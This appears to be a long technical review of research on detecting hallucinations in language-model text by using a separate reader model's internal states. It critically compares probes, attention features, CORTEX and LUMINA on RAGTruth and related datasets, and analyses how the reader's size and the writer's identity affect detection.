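In *A Single Direction of Truth* (July 2025), O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues tested a separate reader model on text by closed models. They started with 2,000 examples from two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini replaced a sentence in each summary with one that was either faithful to the article or contained an invented detail.

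An unaltered Gemma-2 model read the article and the summary in one pass. The probe used the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop, at one layer. That state can combine information from the article and the whole sentence. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the probe had an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and stayed above 0.95 from layer 17 to layer 37.

O'Neill and colleagues also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories with endings written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The first sentence of each story establishes a fact, such as that Jack has been bald for ten years. Several neutral sentences follow, and the ending is either consistent with the fact or contradicts it. In one version Jack goes to the barber for scalp oil, and in the other he goes for a haircut. Detecting the contradiction requires the general knowledge that bald men don't need haircuts, as well as a comparison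 with the first sentence.

The same reader's F1 fell to 0.75 on these stories, and the largest Gemma-2 reached 0.84. If half of the endings are contradictory, as the pairing suggests, flagging every story gives an F1 of 0.67, so the 9-billion-parameter reader did only moderately better than that. Its F1 rose to 0.89 after O'Neill and colleagues trained the reader itself on 1,000 correct endings and then fitted a new probe. This training may help the reader process the stories, but it may also fit the reader to o4-mini's wording of correct endings.

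The near-perfect news results need similar caution, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to produce the hallucinations. One prompt required a made-up detail, and the other allowed only information from the article. The two prompts may lead to differences in wording that reveal the label without any comparison with the article, a risk that O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also transferred well from one news collection to the other, but the same model had followed the same prompts for both, so a difference in wording would have transferred too.

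Other experiments suggest how much easier it can be to detect synthetic errors than natural ones. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, probes trained on edited news summaries had an F1 of 0.86 on other edited summaries and 0.66 on natural errors. Singh and colleagues reported AUCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, where the errors they describe are substitutions of one name or thing for another. With the same reader models, they reported AUCs of no more than 0.84 on RAGTruth, whose errors are natural.

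### Steering a model with the probe's direction

O'Neill and colleagues also asked whether the direction w that their probe uses plays any part in producing hallucinations. They trained a probe at layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and had this same model summarise news articles. At the start of each summary, they changed the layer's hidden state once:

h → h + α · w / ‖w‖

Dividing w by its length ‖w‖ means that α alone sets the size of the change. For each value of α tested, from −60 to 60, GPT-4.1 judged 128 generated summaries. At α = 60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations. At α = −60, 35% did, but the model also repeated itself in 84% of the summaries, compared with less than 5% at α = 60.

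The direction affects what the model writes, but it may not represent hallucination specifically. A summary that repeats itself makes fewer new claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. When the team ran a probe for the 9-billion-parameter reader over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were full of repetition. The direction may partly separate new content from repeated content, which would also help detect hallucinations that add a detail to a summary.

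Someone checking a closed model's answers cannot use steering, because it requires changing the writer's hidden states. The experiment used the same open model, Gemma-2, as both writer and reader, so it supports a claim about how Gemma-2 works but does not show that a reader can correct another model's text.

### Replacing the document with random ones

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) measures the document's influence by comparing, at every token of the answer, the model's next-token probabilities given the retrieved document with its probabilities given random documents. If the retrieved document contains the year 1891 and the answer has reached "Curie left Warsaw in", that document should move much of the probability to "1891", while random documents should not.

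They measure the difference by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions. With the similarity measure they chose, it simplifies to

E = ½ ‖μ_real − μ_random‖²

Each μ is an average of the model's vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary, scaled to length 1 and weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A second score, I, is higher when the model's final prediction appears only in its late layers. Yeh and colleagues interpret this as heavier use of stored knowledge. The hallucination score is half of I minus half of E, averaged over the answer's tokens, and needs no labelled training data.

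Yeh and colleagues designed the scores to describe how a writer uses its document, but they also computed them with models other than the writer. Six reader models checked answers by seven writer models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama-2-7B was at least about as good as Llama-3-8B at detecting errors in Llama-3-8B's answers, and both gave stable results across writers. A score that still works when a different model computes it probably measures how well the text fits the document more than anything internal to the writer.

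Llama-3-8B is a fairly weak baseline to match, since its AUC of 0.745 when reading its own text was the lowest among the four models that Yeh and colleagues tested that way. Llama-2-13B had the highest, 0.857. They conclude only that the reader does not always have to be the model that wrote the text. They also examined 40 of their method's mistakes on RAGTruth and traced most of them to wrong labels or poor documents, so some of the remaining error may come from the dataset rather than the detector.

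### Attention to the document

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues used the reader's attention to the document as a direct sign that the reader was comparing the answer with it. Each attention step has several heads, and each head distributes weights over the earlier tokens. For every head in every layer, they measured how much of the weight from the answer's tokens fell on the document. They expected the reader to draw more on the document when the answer was supported, and more on its own stored associations when the answer was unsupported.

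They also follow this attention through the answer. For answer token i, they compute

τᵢ = (1 / (L·H)) Σ αᵢₜ

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and the sum covers every head and every document token t. If the heads give the document an average of 30% of their attention, τᵢ is 0.3. The detector uses the lowest τ in the answer, the variance and the slope from beginning to end. The lowest value could expose one unsupported name in an otherwise faithful answer.

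Some of the other features in the set of eighteen measure how widely attention spreads and how large the hidden states and feed-forward outputs are. Others track how the reader's prediction changes between layers and the probability the reader assigns to the answer. Two simple text features measure the answer's length relative to the document's and the word overlap between the two. Several classifiers then combine the features, and another classifier combines their outputs.

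Attention to the document and the spread of attention account for over 88% of the importance that one of these classifiers, a random forest, assigns to its inputs. Each of the two has a separate value for every head in every layer, so together they supply between 85% and 96% of the individual inputs, depending on the reader. Their share of the importance is about what their number alone would produce, so it is not evidence that they are especially informative.

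O'Neill and colleagues found no stable pattern in attention heads when they traced which parts of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 raised the score of a probe at layer 10. The consistent contributions came from the feed-forward steps of layers 7 to 9. The results are compatible because attention may bring information from the document into the hidden states before the feed-forward steps turn it into the signal a probe uses.

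On RAGTruth, the best version of Singh and colleagues' detector had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the reader model. However, one of its eighteen features is the score from another hallucination detector, Vectara's HHEM-2.1. Without results for a version that omits this score, we can't tell how much the reader model's internal signals contribute.

Singh and colleagues report a higher AUC than the 0.733 they cite for ReDeEP, a method that uses the writer's own internal states. This lead may not show that cross-reading is better than self-reading, because ReDeEP's accuracy depends heavily on the writer. Yeh and colleagues measured its AUC at 0.727 for Llama-2-7B and 0.806 for Llama-2-13B, a difference almost as large as the lead. Singh and colleagues also trained their classifiers on thousands of labelled RAGTruth answers, while ReDeEP combines only two scores.

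Their results by writer are not usable evidence either. They report AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 for their two best readers, including 0.849 on "GPT-4", but their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer. They instead divided the test answers into artificial groups of 377, so the AUCs show some variation within the test set but don't measure detection on any particular writer's text.

The reader also often received only part of the evidence, because Singh and colleagues cut documents off after 1,200 characters in training. RAGTruth's source material averages 381 words, probably about twice that length, and the reader could not use support for a claim if it came after the cutoff. They also tested the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a separate collection whose documents average about 3,000 characters. The AUCs were only 0.73 to 0.77, and six to nine of the signals, depending on the reader,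 reversed direction.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues presented in June 2026, detects individual unsupported tokens by having the reader process the same answer twice. The input contains the question, the document and the answer the first time, and only the question and the answer the second time. For answer token i, the method subtracts one hidden state from the other:

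Δhᵢ = hᵢ(ref) − hᵢ(no-ref)

Here "ref" means that the reference document is present. The answer's tokens are identical in both inputs, so much of what the two hidden states have in common cancels out, leaving the change that the document causes. Furumai and colleagues expect this change to be stronger or more coherent for supported tokens.

Suppose a document gives a train's departure time as 9 and the journey time as 2 hours. The answer is "9 + 2 = 11", and for simplicity only the three numbers count as tokens. If hidden states had just two numbers each, they might look like this:

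| Token | With document | Without document | Δh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 11 | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The document changes the hidden states of "9" and "2" considerably but hardly affects that of "11". The reader can compute 11 from the earlier numbers in the answer, even without the document. A detector that used only Δh could wrongly flag "11" as unsupported because of this small change.

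To correct for such indirect support, CORTEX calculates how much of the document's influence is already present in the earlier answer tokens that the current token attends to. It subtracts this from the token's own change:

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over earlier answer tokens j

If "11" gives 0.5 of its attention to "9" and 0.3 to "2", the sum is 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.4) = (0.58, 0.42). The residual c is then (0.1, 0.1) − (0.58, 0.42) = (−0.48, −0.32). An invented token with the same Δh but no attention to tokens that the document has influenced would have a residual of (0.1, 0.1). A small neural network receives both Δh and c, so it can learn to distinguish the two cases.

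The last step uses the fact that hallucinated tokens usually come in runs. Let sᵢ be the network's score for token i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the token is hallucinated and 0 if it is supported. CORTEX gives every possible sequence of labels a weight:

weight(z) = Π φᵢ(zᵢ) × Π ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁)

The factor φᵢ is sᵢ for the label 1 and 1 − sᵢ for the label 0. The factor ρ is 0.993 if two neighbouring labels match and 0.007 if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the sequences that label it hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all sequences.

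Suppose the network's scores for "9", "2" and "11" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The sequence in which all three are supported has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.993², or 0.319. The sequence in which only "11" is hallucinated has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.993 × 0.007, or 0.003. The weights of all eight sequences add up to 0.329, of which 0.010 comes from sequences that label "11" hallucinated. The smoothed score for "11" is therefore 0.010 / 0.329, or 0.03, which removes the false alarm.

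Smoothing can also help mark a whole invented phrase. If the three tokens of an invented name score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, all three smoothed scores are about 0.93. But it can also erase a correct alarm. If the answer had "12" instead of "11" and the network gave it 0.9, smoothing would lower the score to 0.15. A probability of 0.993 implies runs averaging about 143 tokens, which suits long unsupported passages better than a single wrong number. Furumai and colleagues warn that smoothing can merge separate errors into one long span.

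### Token-level results for CORTEX

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, using answers by all six writers. The comparison below is with RAGLens, their strongest baseline on this data. Like CORTEX, RAGLens uses the reader's internal states, but from only one reading, with the document present. The numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve for individual tokens. Random scores would give roughly 0.05.

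| Reader | RAGLens | RAGLens, smoothed | CORTEX, unsmoothed | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

CORTEX scores higher than RAGLens with every reader, but smoothing RAGLens's scores in the same way removes much of the difference. Smoothed RAGLens has a slightly higher AUC than CORTEX with Llama (0.930 to 0.927) and Mistral (0.927 to 0.924). The second reading therefore seems to help place hallucinated tokens near the top of the ranking, but it doesn't consistently improve the ranking as a whole.

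With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the team added the parts of CORTEX one at a time. Using Δh alone gave a precision-recall area of 0.47. Adding the residual c, which corrects for indirect support, raised it to 0.53, and smoothing raised it by about the same amount, to 0.59. The corresponding AUCs were 0.907, 0.916 and 0.937.

On HalluRAG, a second collection of answers about Wikipedia passages, CORTEX had token-level AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84. GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in HalluRAG, so every word in an unsupported sentence counts as hallucinated, even words that the document supports. This makes HalluRAG a weaker test of whether CORTEX can locate an error exactly.

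Furumai and colleagues treated every answer as if a closed model had written it, and their method never uses the writing model's internal states. But they trained and tested on answers from the same writing models and did not break the results down by model. Their experiments show that the method works on a mixture of writing models seen in training, but not how it would perform on a new one.

### One probe for six writers

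In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues addressed that question with a much simpler detector, a linear probe on the average of the answer's hidden states. O'Neill and colleagues could read a single full stop because the possible hallucination was always in the last sentence, but in a natural answer it can occur anywhere. In preliminary tests, averaging beat reading one token by at least 0.07 AUC with every reader and at every layer tried. Averaging may still dilute the signal from a short error in a long answer.

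Before fitting the probe, they rescale each of the d numbers in the average to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then reduce the result to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training examples vary most. The whole calculation is

x = Wᵀ · S⁻¹(h − μ), and p = sigmoid(v·x + b)

where μ contains the means, S is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations, W holds the 512 directions, and v and b are the probe's learned numbers. These steps are all linear up to the sigmoid, so they combine into one ordinary probe with weights S⁻¹Wv. The projection adds no work at detection time. It only restricts which probes the training can find.

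That restriction matters because RAGTruth has only 15,090 training answers, and an unrestricted probe with up to 5,120 weights could fit them almost perfectly. Without the projection, the AUC was as high as 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. The projection raised the AUC on new answers to 0.88–0.89, depending on the reader. A stronger penalty on large weights, without any projection, worked slightly better still. The probe's fit to the training data therefore has to be limited somehow, and projection is one convenient way to do it.

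The table gives the AUCs for the probe on Qwen2.5-14B, with 450 test answers by each writer.

| Writer | Answers with a hallucination | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |

The AUC averages 0.857 across the six writers but is 0.894 when all their answers are pooled. Pooling makes the task easier because it adds comparisons between writers. A probe gets a higher pooled AUC if it generally scores Mistral's answers above GPT-4's, even if it cannot tell which of GPT-4's answers are wrong. Such differences don't help someone who is checking a single closed model, so the results for individual writers are more relevant.

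The AUCs are lowest for the two closed models, but these models also hallucinated least, and a better model's remaining errors may be subtler. RAGTruth has no closed model with a high error rate, so we can't tell from it whether being closed matters. The estimates are also imprecise. Only 42 of GPT-4's test answers contain a hallucination, which gives its AUC a standard error of about 0.04.

Even so, the probe works on closed models' text, and on open models' text it compares well with detectors that use the writing model's own internal states. On Llama-2-13B's answers, its AUC is 0.916, compared with 0.857 for the detector that Yeh and colleagues built on Llama's own states. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while their method does not learn from labels. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a matching probe on each open writing model's own hidden states, so their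 experiment does not measure how much detection suffers when a different model reads the text.

Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the answer. O'Neill and colleagues had published such a probe 15 months earlier, and *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* had tested the idea in 2023. Rathmayr and colleagues cite *LUMINA* as a method that needs the writer's internal states, but Yeh and colleagues had also run it with other models reading text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The new part of Rathmayr and colleagues' study is mainly its tests on writers that were absent from training.

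### Leaving a writer out of the training data

The cross-reading test of Obeso and colleagues could not separate the effect of a different reader from that of unfamiliar text. Rathmayr and colleagues can separate the two because none of their readers wrote any of the answers. If they train the probe without GPT-4's answers and then test it on them, only the probe's familiarity with the writer changes.

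They did this for each writer in turn, keeping the number of training answers the same. The AUC rose by an average of 0.002 to 0.004 across writers, depending on the reader. For individual writers, it changed by between −0.012 and +0.027.

This design was flawed because all six models had received the same tasks. A probe tested on GPT-4's summary of an article might have trained on five other summaries of that article. In a second test, the team therefore also kept the test articles and questions out of the training data. The probe not trained on the writer's text then did worse by 0.003 on average, with changes from −0.018 to +0.013 across the six writers.

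Because the training set stayed the same size, including one writer's answers meant removing some answers by the other writers. In the third test, the team measured the effect of this displacement alone, which was about 0.001. After they subtracted it, leaving a writer out of the training set changed the AUC by 0.001 on average, with a range from −0.011 to +0.013.

Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that AUC falls by at most about 0.02 when the writer is absent from the probe's training data, though this bound does not show that the drop is zero. The result supports the view that any competent reader can detect the signs of hallucination, because AUC should have fallen further if the probe mainly recognised each writer's own style of error.

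The bound applies to models similar to those still in the training data. When GPT-4 is held out, the training data still includes GPT-3.5, and when one Llama 2 model is held out, it still includes the other two. Holding out both OpenAI models at once would be a harder test, and it could be run with the existing RAGTruth data.

Detectors' performance falls far more with new kinds of documents and labels than with a new writer. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without further training. The AUCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Dialogue was new to the probes, but RAGTruth includes summaries, and the AUCs on those were 0.10 to 0.17 higher than on HaluEval's. The performance of Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors for short factual answers also fell more with a new type of question than with a new writer.

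### Facts that the document leaves out

These detectors look only for source hallucinations, so their success does not show that an outside reader can check facts from memory. In one of Furumai and colleagues' examples, CORTEX gave high scores to advice that may well have been sensible but that the passages did not support.

Rathmayr and colleagues' training experiments suggest that detecting wrong answers and detecting unsupported ones are partly different tasks. They trained probes on between 100,000 and 429,000 answers that the readers saw without documents, labeled by how well each answer matched the correct one. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72, far below those of probes trained on 15,090 answers with documents. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, such as the layer and numerical precision. Compared with RAGTruth probes that also lacked the projection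 to 512 numbers, the gap shrank to 0.08 to 0.21 but remained for all four readers.

Neither that experiment nor the work of O'Neill and colleagues included the reverse test, in which a probe trained with documents checks facts without them. Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), summarizing their work in *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, list gaps in world knowledge among the problems that their probe leaves unsolved. For a biography that a closed model writes from memory, the relevant evidence still comes from Obeso and colleagues and from the experiments on trivia questions, where the reader's own knowledge matters.

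## Whether larger readers close the gap

Larger models usually learn more facts, so a user might narrow the knowledge gap by choosing a larger reader. The benefit depends on which of the writer's statements the extra knowledge covers.

### A simple model of the reader's knowledge

Suppose a reader recognises a share k_t of the writer's true statements as true and gives them a low score. It recognises a share k_f of the false statements as false and gives them a high score. It gives all other statements the same middle score.

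The AUC compares every false statement with every true one and counts a tie as half. If the reader recognises either statement in a pair, the false one scores higher. If it recognises neither, the scores tie. The chance of a tie is (1 − k_t)(1 − k_f), and each tie loses half a point, so

AUC = 1 − ½(1 − k_t)(1 − k_f)

For a text with 900 true statements, the last column below shows what happens if the user flags every statement the reader does not recognise as true.

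| Case | k_t | k_f | AUC | True statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 450 |
| Stronger writer that states more obscure truths | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 630 |
| Larger reader | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.955 | 270 |

At the starting point, a threshold above the middle score catches half of the false statements with no false alarms. To catch the rest, the user has to lower the threshold below the middle score, which makes every unfamiliar truth a false alarm. A stronger writer adds 180 of these false alarms but lowers the AUC by only 0.05.

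Real readers also learn false claims. If the reader gives a low score to a share m of the false statements because it has learned the same mistakes as the writer, the AUC falls by a further m/2. At the starting point, an m of 0.1 lowers the AUC from 0.875 to 0.825. Reducing k_f from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower it only half as much, so a shared mistake reduces the AUC more than a missing fact does. The formula also leaves out signs of falsehood in the wording, which a reader could detect without having learned the facts.

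### Reader size and factual hallucinations

In the cross-reading test by Obeso and colleagues, larger readers did better, and all readers did worse on text by larger writers. The formula fits both results. Larger writers may lower k_t by stating more facts that a smaller reader cannot verify, as the team suggests, or lower k_f by inventing more convincingly. The AUC cannot separate these explanations, but counting the true statements flagged and the false ones missed at a fixed threshold could.

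Obeso and colleagues also warn that the larger readers had more trainable adapter parameters, which may explain part of their lead. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, compared with 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and its hidden states are twice as long, so the same adapter settings give it roughly five times as many trainable parameters.

A partial check with linear probes, which have no adapters, suggests that the adapters do not create the larger reader's advantage. When the two Llama models read their own long answers, the larger one led by 0.013 with linear probes and by 0.011 with adapters. But the larger model was also reading answers written by a larger model, which should make its task harder. When both models read the same 224 answers by the 8-billion-parameter model, the larger reader led by 0.023.

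A larger writer's uncertainty also seems to predict its errors less well. On TriviaQA, the writer's entropy had an AUC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.84 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the linear probe's AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95. An outside reader has no access to the writer's entropy, but this may be less of a disadvantage when the writer is large.

The table below compares two large readers with the two small ones that Tan and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUC of 0.825. λ is the weight on the reader's score.

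| Reader | Reader alone | λ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 1.00 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.85 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best weight for the writer's score was zero, so the writer's hidden states added nothing to those of a reader ten times its size. This is the clearest case of a larger reader more than making up for the loss of the writer's states, but it comes from one writer and one set of questions.

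*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers a wider range, with probes on models of five families from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its measure is the error, E = 1 − AUC. On a truth-judgement task, the error falls with model size as a power law:

E = c · N^(−a)

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. Each doubling of N therefore removes the same percentage of the remaining error. If the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.975, the error halves both times, but the second gain in AUC is half as large as the first. So a steady trend can look as if it is levelling off in a plot of AUC.

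Model size predicts accuracy less reliably across model families than within one. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a method that judges truthfulness from signals in a model's feed-forward layers. The method's accuracy rose from 70.3% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to 78.4% with the 9-billion-parameter version, and from 66.0% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 70.2% with the 13-billion-parameter version. But the larger Llama 2 only matched the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which is a newer model.

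In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, the Qwen reader did better than SmolLM2's own hidden states, even though Qwen has 1.5 billion parameters and SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion. Parameter count therefore cannot explain the result. Qwen may have learned more facts, which would help because SmolLM2 answered questions from memory, or it may represent text better.

There may also be a minimum useful size. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports no measurable hallucination signal in the hidden states of its three smallest models, at any position in the generated text. It reports that the signal becomes usable between about 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. However, one of the small models, Pythia-410M, reached an AUC of 0.67 at its best position, so the signal may be weak at this size rather than absent.

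### Larger readers that see only the question

In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues repeated their question-only test with Qwen3-32B as a fourth writer. On the full factual sets, the best of the smaller models predicted Qwen3-32B's success slightly better than its own hidden states did, by 0.006 to 0.014 of AUC. On the disagreement subsets, Qwen3-32B's own states were better by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but no better on Mintaka. Using a much smaller reader therefore reduced AUC only slightly, if at all, at least for predicting which questions the larger model would get right.

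Qwen3-32B, used as an outside reader, did not eliminate the three smaller models' lead on the disagreement subsets, although it is about four times their size. But knowing the right answer helps a reader reject a wrong one much more than it helps the reader predict whether another model will answer correctly. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a larger reader would help detect hallucinations in finished text.

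### When a lead in accuracy helps

On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation between a reader's lead in accuracy over the writer and the AUC of their cross-model perplexity (0.11 in one part of the paper and 0.12 in another). Readers 6 points more accurate than the writer did as well as those 47 points more accurate. The best results came from pairs of models of similar size but different families, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more than a lead in ability.

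Every reader in the paper's main table has 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the writers range from 0.5 to 8 billion. When a reader is far ahead of the writer, it is mostly because the writer is weak rather than because the reader is unusually knowledgeable. The result shows that a reader doesn't need to be much better than the writer, but it is weak evidence about the effect of switching to a larger reader.

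On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.63, with a mean AUC of 0.78 for pairs with large leads and 0.59 for pairs with small ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to knowledge the reader has and the writer lacks. But the paper separately labels results obtained without supporting passages, so this correlation seems to come from the version where the models also received passages. If so, the stronger readers may instead have used the passages better. On school mathematics problems, the correlation was −0.22, which is compatible with no effect.

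The closest case to a reader weaker than its writer was Qwen2.5-7B reading Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers, where the reader led by only one point. The reader's perplexity had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the writer's entropy had an AUC of 0.85. A weaker reader might also do badly, though a trained probe could avoid some of the errors that come from using raw probabilities.

### Reader size and source hallucinations

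When the reader has the source document, k_t should depend much less on the reader's size.

The main results on RAGTruth fit this expectation. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues had AUCs of 0.879 with Qwen2.5-3B, 0.884 with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.888 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5-14B. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±0.013, and the team did not test the differences between readers. Writer size had no clear effect either, since the 14-billion-parameter reader did best on the middle-sized of the three Llama 2 writers.

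Results differed more between tasks than the overall figures show. On summaries, the four readers' AUCs ranged from 0.770 to 0.838, and the 14-billion-parameter reader scored highest. On question answering, they ranged only from 0.858 to 0.870, and the same reader scored lowest.

Overfitting can also make larger readers look worse than smaller ones, because their hidden states are longer and give the probe more weights to fit. When Rathmayr and colleagues left out the projection to 512 numbers, the AUC fell from 0.851 with Qwen2.5-3B to 0.801 with Qwen2.5-14B.

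Singh and colleagues tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the readers' best AUCs on RAGTruth spanned only 2.3 points. A Llama reader with 3 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 8 billion, 0.822 to 0.819. They call this a counterexample to the idea that larger models are better and suggest that the arrangement of attention heads matters more. But with about 2,260 test answers, the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.01, so a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance. The classifiers also had more features to learn from with the larger model, 2,135 instead of 1,419, which could have caused some overfitting.

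The design also brings the seven readers' results closer together. The score from Vectara's detector is the same whichever model reads the text, and the length and word-overlap features depend little on the reader. Shortening the documents also kept larger readers from using the removed evidence.

Larger readers did better in every model family on the paper's other datasets: ANLI and MiniCheck's synthetic data, which test whether a text supports a claim, and MedHallu, which contains medical answers.

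| Readers | RAGTruth | LLM-AggreFact | MiniCheck | ANLI | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 7B | 0.825 → 0.834 | 0.743 → 0.756 | 0.784 → 0.838 | 0.886 → 0.938 | 0.974 → 0.990 |
| Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 0.814 → 0.836 | 0.741 → 0.768 | 0.798 → 0.835 | 0.894 → 0.927 | 0.965 → 0.985 |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.822 → 0.819 | 0.733 → 0.751 | 0.809 → 0.834 | 0.901 → 0.917 | 0.977 → 0.983 |

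The AUC rises in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Singh and colleagues describe the benefit on MedHallu as modest and attribute it to larger models' medical knowledge. But the benefit is large when measured as error, which falls from 0.026 to 0.010 for the Qwen reader. The conclusion that detection levels off regardless of reader size therefore fits RAGTruth much better than the other datasets. Mistakes in RAGTruth's labels may contribute to the leveling off, because they limit the AUC any reader can reach.

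Size also matters when the reader has to draw an inference, as on ContraTales. When O'Neill and colleagues compared layers, the best F1 rose from 0.70 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's 0.75 comes from a separate comparison of detectors. Most of the improvement over flagging every story therefore appears only in the largest model. Finding invented details in news summaries is much easier, and GPT-2 small, with only 124 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.78 on that task.

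Training on similar text can partly make up for a reader's smaller size. After training on correct ContraTales endings, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 reached an F1 of 0.89, higher than the 27-billion-parameter model without that training. The same training raised F1 by 0.17 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and by 0.10 for GPT-2 small.

### Comparing the effects of size

The factual tests cover a wider range of reader sizes than most of the source tests, so the two groups' differences in AUC aren't directly comparable. The next table gives the percentage of the error that each doubling of the reader's size removes, calculated from the papers' AUCs and the models' nominal sizes.

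| Test | Readers | AUC | Error removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, SciQ | Llama, 3B → 70B | 0.813 → 0.874 | 8% |
| Tan and colleagues, SciQ | Qwen2.5, 3B → 72B | 0.813 → 0.869 | 7% |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, RAGTruth | Qwen2.5, 3B → 14B | 0.879 → 0.894 | 6% |
| Singh and colleagues, RAGTruth | Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | 0.814 → 0.836 | 6% |
| Singh and colleagues, RAGTruth | Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 7B | 0.825 → 0.834 | 1% |
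| Singh and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.822 → 0.819 | −1% |
| Singh and colleagues, MedHallu | Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 7B | 0.974 → 0.990 | 22% |

On this scale, two of the four RAGTruth comparisons are close to the factual ones. Part of the apparent difference between factual and source hallucinations comes from the range of reader sizes each group tried. The percentages are rough because each depends on only two AUCs. Changing the 14-billion-parameter reader's AUC by 0.01 would turn its 6% into 2% or 10%. Even so, the table doesn't support a rule that reader size matters for facts but not when the reader has a document. The difficulty of the task seems to matter at least as much.

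### Writers much larger than the reader

The idea that larger writers' errors are harder to detect goes back at least to Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on a knowledge graph, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Larger models hallucinated less when trained on the same set of facts, but detectors had a lower area under the precision-recall curve on the larger models' remaining errors.

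This measure depends on how often the writer hallucinates, although Hron and colleagues chose it on the grounds that it does not. When fabrications are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, so larger writers, which fabricate less often, would get lower scores even if each of their errors were just as easy to detect. The pattern that Obeso and colleagues found is better evidence because they used the ordinary AUC, which does not depend on how often the writer hallucinates.

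Hron and colleagues also report that larger detectors did better on a given writer's output, but by "larger" they mean that they retrained the whole model instead of adding only a new output layer. Every detector started from the writer itself, so they did not test outside readers of different sizes.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how well detection would work if the writer knew far more than any available reader. If the reader recognised none of the writer's true statements, k_t would be 0 and the AUC would be ½(1 + k_f). With k_f at 0.5, the AUC would still be 0.75, because the reader could reject half of the false statements. But a much stronger writer would also stop making most of the mistakes the reader can recognise, so k_f would probably fall. With k_t at 0.1 and k_f at 0.2, the AUC would be only 0.64.

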